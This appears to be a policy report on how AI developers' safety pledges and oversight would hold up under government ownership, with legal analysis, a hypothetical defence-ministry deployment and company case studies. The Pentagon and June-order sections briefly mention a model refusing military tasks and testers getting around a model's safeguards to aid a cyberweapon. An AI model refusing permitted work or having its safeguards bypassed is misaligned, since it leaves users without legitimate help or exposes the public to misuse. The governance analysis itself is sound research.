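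SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has violated the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" through a catastrophic risk. Reports that the developer has not followed its framework are covered because it must legally follow it. An employee who proves that the report contributed to a dismissal can win unless the company shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

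If the laboratory became a federal agency, its staff would rely mainly on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Act protects employees who report illegality, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But if the company's safety pledge had become a mere agency policy, ignoring it might not be illegal, and an employee who reported the breach would then have to argue that it was dangerous. The Act does not cover the main intelligence agencies, whose staff have narrower protection.

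The federal process can also be too slow to help an employee worried about a model release a month away. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights. The government dismissed him in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015.

Outside evaluators depend on access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic may require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. If a government bought Anthropic's shares, this arrangement would continue until it expired or the new directors ended it. If Anthropic became part of a department, METR's staff would probably need security clearances. New federal contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience,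 paying for work done but not lost profits. If METR lost access, it could tell the public.

### How regulators treat public bodies

Some laws would still apply to a government developer, but a regulator might hesitate to enforce them. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) examines whether this happens under two American environmental laws that apply to both public and private facilities. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants (346 public) and 1,009 hospitals (186 public) from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, most of them public, from 2010 to 2013. The analysis adjusts for the facilities' characteristics and past violations, local economic conditions, and differences between states and years.

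| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in general | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely |
| Any punitive measure after a clean air violation | 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
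| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

The researchers argue that a company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. Fining a public body takes money from the public that the regulator serves, and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam. A national AI laboratory with the president's support would have even more powerful allies.

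The evidence is mixed. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility with reportable air pollution, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, analyzed more than two million records of drinking water violations and also found more health violations by public systems, but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. Some private utilities never submitted required samples, possibly to avoid discovering an expensive problem. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, which covers 52,011 systems, found that private ones did worse on both procedures and results. The small systems that Konisky and Teodoro left out may explain part of the disagreement.

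Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied how 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states responded to Clean Water Act enforcement between 1997 and 2016 (University of Kansas, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*). Enforcement reduced later violations at government-owned facilities but had no measurable effect at private ones. Municipal wastewater plants broke pollution limits more often than private facilities, and regulators took action against them more often. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, had fewer violations than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

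Public managers may therefore respond to a regulator even when a fine would not hurt them personally. But most of the public facilities in these studies belonged to towns, counties or local districts, and their regulators were state or federal agencies. Konisky and Teodoro's sample included only 15 federal power plants. If California tried to regulate a federal AI laboratory, the positions would be reversed, with a state enforcing its rules against the national government.

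### What a takeover adds

Public ownership also gives outsiders some powers they lack over a private company. A legislature can question the responsible minister or agency head and control the laboratory's budget. Congress could, for example, forbid spending on the deployment of any model above a stated threshold. Officials who knowingly violate such a ban can face discipline or prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutions are practically unheard of. A spending ban would be closer to undertaking IV than anything in SB 53 is, because it would forbid the release itself.

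Public auditors would also gain access. The Government Accountability Office reports to Congress on federal programmes, much as the National Audit Office reported on the British Steel intervention. Neither can stop a release, but both can check whether an agency follows its own procedures.

An inspector general, a watchdog inside a federal agency, would come closest to replacing an embedded evaluator. Inspectors general can demand the agency's documents and report to Congress. The defence secretary can block an audit on national security grounds but has to explain the decision to Congress. The president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

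The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and government-controlled corporations, so journalists could request a nationalized laboratory's test results. The agency could withhold classified information and trade secrets, and Congress could exempt the laboratory, as the British government did when it nationalized the bank Northern Rock.

An American court can also set aside an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 if the decision is unlawful or arbitrary. An agency must follow its own binding regulations until it changes them. If a department issued the developer's safety framework as a regulation, it would usually have to publish a proposed change and consider comments before weakening it. English law can give weight even to an informal policy. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office for applying a secret detention policy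 that contradicted its published one. Unlike the company, a ministry that adopted the framework as its own policy would therefore need a good reason to depart from it.

The main obstacle in American courts is standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their communications. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the harm they feared was too speculative. Someone who feared a catastrophe from an unreleased model would have at least as much difficulty establishing standing.

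For a developer under the control of the US federal government, the position would be roughly as follows.

| Lever | Private developer | State-owned company | State organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Attorney general can seek penalties | Uncertain, because of the definition of "person" and federal immunity | Very unlikely without Congress's consent |
| EU AI Act | Applies to models on the EU market | Applies to models on the EU market | Applies to models on the EU market, but the US could dispute a fine |
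| Deception law | FTC and state attorneys general | Probably applies to commercial claims | Probably does not apply |
| Securities suits | Available to investors | Available while outsiders hold shares or bonds | Effectively unavailable |
| Shareholders | Can vote and sometimes sue | Only minority holders, if any remain | None |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and other employment laws | State law if it still applies, possibly federal law | Federal law, narrower for intelligence staff |
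| Outside evaluators | Access by contract | Access until the contract ends | Access only if the government agrees |
| Legislature | Can hold hearings and pass laws | Can also question the government as owner | Can also control the budget |
| Auditors and inspectors general | Little access | Depends on the takeover law | Access, with security exceptions |
| Freedom of information | Does not apply to the company | Applies if the government controls the company, unless Congress exempts it | Applies, with security exceptions |
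| Judicial review of agency decisions | Not available | Rarely available | Available to a claimant with standing |

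## The Seoul commitments under a government chain of command

The Seoul commitments assume that a developer's home government advises and evaluates it from outside. If a minister or military commander gives the developer its orders, the government is evaluating work it directed, and it can order the developer to do what the commitments forbid.

| Undertaking | Under a minister or commander | Result |
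|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | The laboratory can still test its models, but a home government's evaluation is now internal | Partly works, partly circular |
| II. Set thresholds | The state advises itself on how much risk to accept | Circular |
| III. Explain mitigations | Engineers can do the same work as before | Works |
| IV. Stop if the risk stays too high | A superior can order deployment | Conflicts with lawful orders |
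| V. Keep investing in safety | Depends on the ministry's budget | Works |
| VI. Internal accountability | Responsibilities are clear, but they all lead up to the minister | Works until the minister disagrees |
| VII. Publish, and share the rest with trusted actors | Officials can classify the results, and the trusted government is the owner | Conflicts with classification, partly circular |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | The ministry can answer that they have none | Works, but guarantees little |

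### Testing and thresholds

Undertakings III and V would change least. A ministry can explain its mitigations and pay for safety research. It may also protect model weights better than a company could, using cleared staff and isolated networks.

Undertaking I is harder to keep in full. In AGORA's copy, developers should consider evaluations by independent evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". After a takeover, the home government owns the developer, so a government evaluation is internal, and the owner chooses the other bodies.

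This matters less if different parts of the government build and test the models. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the technology department, so it could test models from a laboratory in the Ministry of Defence without reporting to the defence secretary. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon. But ministers in both British departments answer to the prime minister, and both American departments answer to the president. If the head of government wants the model, the evaluators can report the risk but cannot appeal to anyone higher.

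Undertaking II has the same weakness. A government usually gains little from lenient thresholds when it only advises a private company on them, but a government that owns the model may want to use it. Nobody outside that government then has a say in how much danger is tolerable.

Allied governments could provide some of the independent testing that a nationalized laboratory would lack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launch. A nationalized American laboratory could still invite the British testers, but the US government, as its owner, might object. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can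 voluntarily give the US government access to a model for 30 days before release, and officials test it in secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework for this arrangement by October, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

### Secrecy

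Undertaking VII calls for weighing the harm of publishing against the benefit to society, and it has no separate exception for national security. American officials can classify information if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, a test mainly of harm. A 2009 executive order forbids them to classify information just to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot see the document have little chance of detecting a violation.

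In practice the two standards may often lead to the same result. A report showing that a model can help people make biological weapons would interest anyone who wanted to do so, and a ministry could therefore keep the details secret without breaking undertaking VII. It would find it harder to justify concealing that a model had crossed a threshold, or that ministers had deployed it anyway.

When a private company shares its unpublished results with its home government, at least one outside organisation sees them in full. A laboratory inside a ministry would satisfy this part of undertaking VII by reporting to its own superiors, so no outside organisation would need to see the results.

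Undertaking VIII would be easy to keep, because developers only have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". A ministry could comply by publishing one sentence saying that nobody outside the government takes part. Governments are the text's first example of an external actor, so a state-owned laboratory might even describe its ministry's review as outside involvement.

### A defence secretary orders deployment

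Suppose Tarn, the imaginary British developer from earlier examples, is now part of the Ministry of Defence. Its newest model gives people with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, which crosses the biological weapons threshold in version five of Tarn's framework. Tarn's engineers add filters and retrain the model, but testers can still get the same help from it within days. Intelligence suggests that a hostile state is preparing a biological attack. The defence secretary wants the model on servers at forty military bases, some abroad, so doctors can use it to identify pathogens and plan treatment.

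A smaller deployment might comply with undertaking IV. The Seoul text lets developers consider the deployment context when they define thresholds, so keeping the model in one guarded building with a few dozen cleared users could count as a mitigation. However, Tarn's security team concludes that if the model were deployed at forty bases, a capable spy agency would probably manage to copy the weights. The risk therefore remains above the threshold, and undertaking IV rules out the deployment.

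If Tarn were still private, the decision would depend on its framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior executives accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. All of these people worked for or governed the company, so the process had little independence. But executives who wanted to go ahead would have to break a published rule, or change it and publish their reasons. The defence secretary could offer them a contract or ask Parliament for emergency powers, but could not simply order them to deploy.

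In the ministry, the evaluators would write the same report and send it to Tarn's director. The director would pass it to the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, who would advise the defence secretary. Government lawyers would check the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which makes it a crime to develop biological weapons but allows work for protective purposes. Because the doctors would use the model to treat patients, the lawyers would probably conclude that the order was lawful. If the ministry had adopted version five as its own policy, a court would probably accept an expected attack as a good reason to depart from it.

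The permanent secretary's one formal way to object is to ask the minister for a written direction. As accounting officer, the permanent secretary answers personally to Parliament for the ministry's spending, and must request a direction before carrying out a proposal that is improper, unfeasible or poor value for money. If the minister gives the direction, the deployment goes ahead. The ministry normally publishes these exchanges but can delay publication if secrecy is in the public interest. This procedure would put the disagreement on record, although its tests concern public money rather than catastrophic risk.

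Further down the chain of command, an evaluator who still disagreed could complain internally or resign. A soldier who refused to install the model could face a court martial for disobeying a lawful command, and the order's conflict with version five would not be a defence.

The defence secretary may still be right. Undertaking IV has no exception for cases where withholding a model is also dangerous, and a responsible minister has to consider that, if the attack comes, doctors without the model may lose patients they could have saved. But the evidence for the attack is secret, and Tarn's evaluators may not be cleared to read it. In that case, the minister would be comparing two risks on the advice of people who each understood only one.

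### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 showed how one government reacted when a developer restricted its use of AI. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

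The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out each side's reasons. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and it argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to limit military operations beyond what the law required. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested at one meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. He thought this would give Anthropic a role in approving operations.

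Anthropic had very little control over how the Pentagon used its models. The restrictions were only contract terms, and the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave the company three days to agree.

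Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 act lets the president make companies put defence orders first, but it is unclear whether it could force a company to change its product or its terms. The court later observed that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

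Anthropic refused, and the government did not use the Defense Production Act. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had justified the designation, emailed Anthropic about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

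According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond before designating it. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which is about adversaries who might sabotage a system. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

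The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, and its order called Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses the "impetus" for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted reasonably and had not retaliated (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

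Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

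If Katsas's reasoning stands, it could count against any supplier that takes undertaking IV seriously. To a commander, a developer that promises to withhold a model when its risks are too high is a supplier that might not deliver. The comparison is inexact, since Anthropic's two restrictions concerned what the military could do with Claude, not whether Claude was safe to release. One administration's dispute with one company is also weak evidence about governments in general.

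If the government had owned Anthropic, it would not have needed either threat, because it could have rewritten the terms of use itself. The company would also have lost its best argument. Anthropic won in California as a private critic whom the government had punished for its speech, but a nationalized laboratory might not have free speech rights against its owner. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government, so Amtrak had to respect other people's freedom of speech.

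Some limits are harder to remove than a contract term because they come from the model's training. In the thought experiment *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a leading laboratory, imagines the Pentagon winning the contract dispute and then finding that the model refuses certain tasks. The government forces the laboratory to train a version that does not refuse, and senior alignment researchers are among the first to resign. This is speculation, but a government would need skilled staff to retrain a model, and some of them might object to the work.

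### The June order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the same government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic considered both models safe enough to deploy. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

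*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought it had probably used a type of letter that can impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation normally held for a new regulation. It was less clear whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counted as an export.

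The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what the technology news site MeriTalk described as several weeks of talks about preventing cyber misuse. Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

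A government can therefore be more cautious than a developer, and it can act faster than any outsider could under a voluntary framework. If Sacks's account is right, the order did what undertaking IV is supposed to do when a developer misjudges its own safeguards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it follows a clear and fair statutory process.

Undertaking IV depends on thresholds that a developer has set in advance, and the June order cited none. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan to restrict other models with similar abilities, and he warned that such an order could bar foreign researchers from working on the flaw that had prompted it. A laboratory inside a defence ministry would have a similar problem with any safety researcher who could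 not get a security clearance.

The Cairo Review also mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government can consider a model too dangerous for the public and still want it for its own intelligence agencies. Undertaking IV applies to both public and government use, because a developer has to keep the risk below the threshold whoever the user is.

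### The government's own safety rules

Governments have their own safety rules, and these sometimes stop military work. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, suspended research on dangerous pathogens at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Its inspectors had found several failures, including in how the laboratory decontaminated its wastewater. The laboratory did not return to full operation until the spring of 2020. The agency could do this because federal law requires even military laboratories to register before they handle certain pathogens, and lets the agency suspend that registration.

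The American rules on AI give no outside body a comparable power over the Pentagon.

| Rule | Status | What would stop a system | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertaking IV | Voluntary | Risk that mitigations cannot keep below the threshold | Nobody, but signatories can revise their approach |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 2023 version in force when the Anthropic dispute began | Failing a senior review before development or before fielding | The deputy defence secretary, for urgent military need |
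| Framework under President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 | Uncertain under President Trump | A prohibited use, or a high-impact use without the required safeguards | An agency's chief AI officer, for the safeguards |
| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Replaced a Biden-era memorandum; excludes national security systems | A high-impact use without the required safeguards | An agency's chief AI officer |
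| Hegseth's AI memorandum, January 2026 | Applies to Pentagon AI contracts | Illegality | Not applicable |

Directive 3000.09 is the closest of these to a military safety framework. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended must break off or get further instructions from its operator. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not cover cyber operations. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the legal review. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive but does not have to approve them.

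The 2024 framework was broader. It prohibited some uses, including removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess and monitor riskier uses. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. The revocation did not name the national security memorandum, but it is unclear how far agencies still apply the framework.

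Hegseth's memorandum is the newest and least restrictive of the Pentagon's rules. A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted. The memorandum also treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and it sets up a process for waiving non-statutory requirements. A safety framework that a laboratory brought into the Pentagon would be a non-statutory requirement, so it could be waived.

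These rules mostly depend on what the government intends to do with an AI system, while Undertaking IV depends on how much harm a model could cause, including after someone steals it. If an American defence secretary gave the order in the Tarn example, Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because a model that helps doctors is not a weapon. The 2024 framework might require an impact assessment, but an official could waive it. The budget office's memorandum would not apply to a national security system. The order would be lawful unless it broke some other law, such as the ban on biological weapons. An officer could not refuse it just because the model had crossed a threshold.

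Congress could change this by treating dangerous models as it treats dangerous pathogens. It could require any laboratory, including a military one, to register a model above a certain threshold with an agency outside the Pentagon, and let that agency suspend the registration if the safeguards failed. The president could still pressure the agency's head, but a defence secretary acting alone could no longer overrule the evaluators.

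## Voluntary conduct codes in companies that passed to state ownership

There is no takeover of a private Seoul signatory to study, so the nearest evidence comes from companies in other industries that had made voluntary promises about the environment or human rights before a state gained control of them. A company can easily stay on a code's list of members after it stops following the code, so each case needs evidence of both membership and conduct.

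### Sakhalin Energy and the whale panel

Sakhalin Energy produces oil and gas off Sakhalin Island in the Russian Far East, near the summer feeding grounds of an endangered population of gray whales. Shell and the Japanese trading houses Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned all of it until April 2007, when Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, bought just over half.

By then Sakhalin Energy had accepted unusually close outside scrutiny. In 2004 banks considering loans for the project were worried about western gray whales, so the company asked IUCN, an international conservation body, to convene a panel of independent scientists. On the panel's advice, the company rerouted an undersea pipeline around a feeding area, at considerable expense. A long-term panel followed in October 2006. The company had to carry out each of its recommendations or explain why not, and IUCN published the recommendations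 and the replies. Reeves, Donovan and Weller (2022), in *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel*, count 639 recommendations from 2004 to 2021, most of them addressed to the company.

The panel continued to speak publicly after Gazprom became the company's majority owner. In July 2007 it warned about the effect of offshore noise on the whales, according to IUCN's *Concern over impact of noise on whales* (2007). The company also took on a new code under Gazprom when it joined the UN Global Compact in November 2009. Members of the Compact promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress.

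The panel lasted mainly because of a $5.3 billion loan that Japan's state development bank and a group of commercial banks made to the project in 2008, a year after Gazprom took control. Under the loan conditions described in IUCN's *Independent Evaluation of the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel (WGWAP)* (2018), the company had to fund the panel, carry out all its reasonable recommendations that complied with Russian law, and keep supporting it until the lenders agreed that it was no longer appropriate.

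Exxon Neftegas, a subsidiary of the American company ExxonMobil, was drilling off the same coast with no such loan condition, and it never formally joined the panel process. It and Sakhalin Energy both carried out seismic surveys in 2015, using loud pulses of sound to map the rock under the seabed. Exxon Neftegas kept an exclusion zone of 500 metres to protect whales. The panel advised Sakhalin Energy to keep a one-kilometre zone, and the Russian authorities required two kilometres. On this point the state-controlled company was more careful than the privately controlled one. Its lenders and regulators had more to do with that than its owners did.

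The arrangement weakened while the loan was still outstanding. The panel's budget grew until 2010, then fell back to its 2006 level by 2018. In 2018 the company spent less than 55% of what it had spent in 2014 on the panel, whale monitoring and observers combined. The evaluators heard several explanations: after 2012 the company could no longer recover the panel's costs under its production-sharing agreement with Russia, the Russian authorities and the shareholders wanted savings, and Shell, which valued the panel for its reputation, was losing influence. Sakhalin Energy gave the evaluators detailed budget figures but later withdrew permission to publish them.

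In 2018 the Russian government also refused a permit for underwater sound monitoring that the company's own whale protection plan required during a seismic survey. Some interviewees suspected that the military was behind the refusal. Without the permit, the company could not fully carry out its plan, even if its managers wanted to. A state that owns an AI developer could similarly prevent it from fully carrying out its safety pledges by refusing outside testers the security clearances they need.

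The panel met for the last time in November 2021. IUCN's *Report of the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel at its 22nd Meeting* (2021) records that nobody had done meaningful monitoring of the whales' habitat for five years, despite repeated requests. The company had also decided not to have an independent observer for its next large seismic survey, although it had included one in its large surveys of 2010 and 2018. The panel closed at the end of March 2022, when IUCN's contract with the company expired.

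The evaluators had anticipated the panel's closure. They expected the company to repay its loans by 2021, and many of their interviewees thought it would then stop paying for the panel. The parties planned the closure before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so neither the war nor the events that followed can explain it.

A second, more complete takeover came that summer. In a decree of 30 June 2022, President Vladimir Putin moved the project from the old company, registered in Bermuda, to a new Russian one. Shell left (Offshore Engineer, *Russia's Sakhalin Energy Resumes Operations in Full After Maintenance*, 2023), while Mitsui kept a stake of 12.5% and Mitsubishi one of 10% (Donaldson, 2023).

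Sakhalin Energy remained a member of the UN Global Compact after the new company replaced the old one. In November 2022 the new company published its report to the Global Compact, Sakhalin Energy's *2022 Communication on Progress*. The UN Global Compact's *Company Information* page still lists it as an active participant and gives the old company's joining date of 18 November 2009. The page also describes its ownership as "Privately Held", although Gazprom is the main shareholder.

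Some of the conduct also continued. At the panel's last meeting, the company had promised to keep its voluntary commitments, including the environmental standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to businesses. Sakhalin Energy's *Non-Financial ESG Report 2024* (2024) describes shipping corridors that avoid the main feeding areas, speed limits, and observers on vessels. The company identified 190 individual whales that year, including 15 calves, and states that no incident involving a marine mammal has occurred since production began.

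Outsiders can no longer check most of this. The company verified the report's data itself, and the section on whales does not mention an outside panel. The whale monitoring it describes is limited to identifying individual whales from photographs and recording where they feed. The company samples seabed life around its platforms, but the panel had also wanted it to sample the whales' prey regularly and monitor sound every year.

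Much of the older public record disappeared for a different reason. According to IUCN's *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel (WGWAP) Archive* (2024), all the panels' work was removed from IUCN's website immediately after the invasion of Ukraine, and IUCN did not release the report of the final meeting at the time. Whale specialists have since recovered much of the material. An outside body can therefore withdraw too, and foreign evaluators might leave a developer whose government became an international outcast.

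### Royal Bank of Scotland

Royal Bank of Scotland was one of the ten banks that launched the Equator Principles in June 2003. A bank that adopts them promises not to finance a large project, such as a dam or a mine, if the borrower will not or cannot meet set environmental and social standards. This promise resembles undertaking IV in form, because the bank must forgo business when a risk is too high.

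The British government became the bank's majority shareholder at the end of 2008. The bank stayed in the scheme throughout majority state ownership, although the government had not decided to protect the code. The government held its shares through a separate company, UK Financial Investments, which was supposed to manage them commercially and leave lending decisions to the bank's board.

In 2009 three campaign groups, including the student network People & Planet, asked the High Court to review the Treasury's failure to make the bank stop financing companies that they said were damaging the climate and violating human rights. The judge refused to let the case go ahead. He accepted the Treasury's policy of staying out of the bank's commercial decisions, and thought that imposing the government's own policies could conflict with the directors' duties to all the shareholders, including private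 investors.

There is less evidence about the bank's conduct. The Principles at that time covered loans for specific projects but not general loans to companies, which were much of what the campaigners objected to. The bank also sold several billion pounds' worth of project loans to a Japanese bank from late 2010, so its promise applied to less of its business. From about 2011 it introduced its own environmental and human rights rules for sectors such as mining and oil. Refused loans rarely become public, so it is hard to know whether state ownership changed how often the bank refused them.

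The bank's conduct code was safe from interference because the state was a passive owner that wanted to resell the bank. A government that took over an AI developer to get its models would have a reason to interfere with the developer's safety pledges.

### Nexen and the Chinese state companies

CNOOC Limited, a subsidiary of China's state offshore oil company, bought the Canadian oil company Nexen for about $15.1 billion. The purchase closed on 25 February 2013 (Torys, *CNOOC Limited completes acquisition of Nexen Inc*, 2013). Nexen had a good reputation on human rights, and Tait reported fears that the deal would undo the company's work (*CNOOC bid puts Nexen’s reputation in play*, 2012). Randy Gossen, who had spent 21 years at Nexen, disagreed and thought the Chinese were keen to do the right thing.

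Nexen had belonged to the UN Global Compact since March 2001, and its formal participation changed little at first after the takeover. The Compact's *Company Information* page shows that Nexen reported in September 2013 and again in June 2015. The 2015 report was rated "Learner", the level for reports that lack a required element, but so was one of its reports from 2011, before the takeover. The Compact later delisted Nexen and gave the reason as "Consolidation of commitment under the parent company". CNOOC Limited listed the Compact's ten principles among the references for its 2018 social responsibility report, but outsiders could no longer read a separate account of Nexen's conduct.

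Nexen also continued for a time to follow Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental code, which includes outside inspections. Independent verifiers visited its North American gas division in September 2014, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care* (2021). Following the code did not guarantee good conduct elsewhere in the company. In July 2015 a pipeline at Nexen's Long Lake oil sands site in Alberta spilled about five million litres of bitumen, water and sand. The next month the provincial regulator ordered the company to shut 95 pipelines because of failures in maintenance and monitoring. Private oil companies have had worse spills, and this one does not prove that the new owner was to blame.

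CNOOC, Nexen's new parent, scored poorly on human rights. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CNOOC (China National Offshore Oil Corporation)* lists its Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores as 3.6 out of 100 in 2018 and 4.2 in 2019, when the average company scored about 25. The benchmark began after the takeover, so it cannot show whether Nexen's own human rights record got worse.

Foreign governments probably helped to keep the codes going. Canada approved the purchase only after CNOOC had made commitments on transparency and governance, and a company that hoped to buy more assets abroad had reason to look respectable. Another Chinese state company, China Minmetals, also took up voluntary codes when it bought mines from the Australian company OZ Minerals in 2009. The mines became a new company, MMG, according to MMG's *Company Overview*. MMG's *DRC Chamber of Mines* states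 that MMG has belonged since that year to the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry body with environmental and social rules for its members. The parent joined the Global Compact in September 2009, according to its *Company Information* page on the UN Global Compact site. Because MMG was a new company, its case doesn't show whether an old promise survives a takeover, but a state owner evidently found such codes useful when it went abroad.

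### Uniper's climate targets

In 2020 the German energy company Uniper set a target of making its European power generation carbon neutral by 2035 and the rest of its business by 2050. Uniper wrote this pledge itself, as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. Germany took ownership of about 99% of the company in December 2022, after Russia had cut off Uniper's gas supplies.

Uniper at first strengthened its climate pledge. In August 2023 it brought its group-wide target forward from 2050 to 2040 and planned to invest more than €8 billion by 2030, largely in cleaner energy. This suited the German government, whose law required climate neutrality by 2045. By 2025 Uniper had cut the planned investment to about €5 billion and extended the period into the early 2030s, because markets for products such as green hydrogen had developed more slowly than it had hoped. It could make both changes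 without outside approval, and a state-owned AI developer could similarly raise a safety threshold one year and lower it the next.

### Comparisons across many companies

State-owned companies are often willing to join voluntary codes. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, 50 oil and gas companies, including 29 national oil companies, signed a charter on cutting emissions from their operations. The host government had promoted the charter, so some may have signed for diplomatic reasons.

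Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos compared listed companies in 45 countries in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*. They found that state-owned companies did more on environmental issues than other companies, especially in the energy sector. The state-owned companies also did better on social issues, but not on governance quality.

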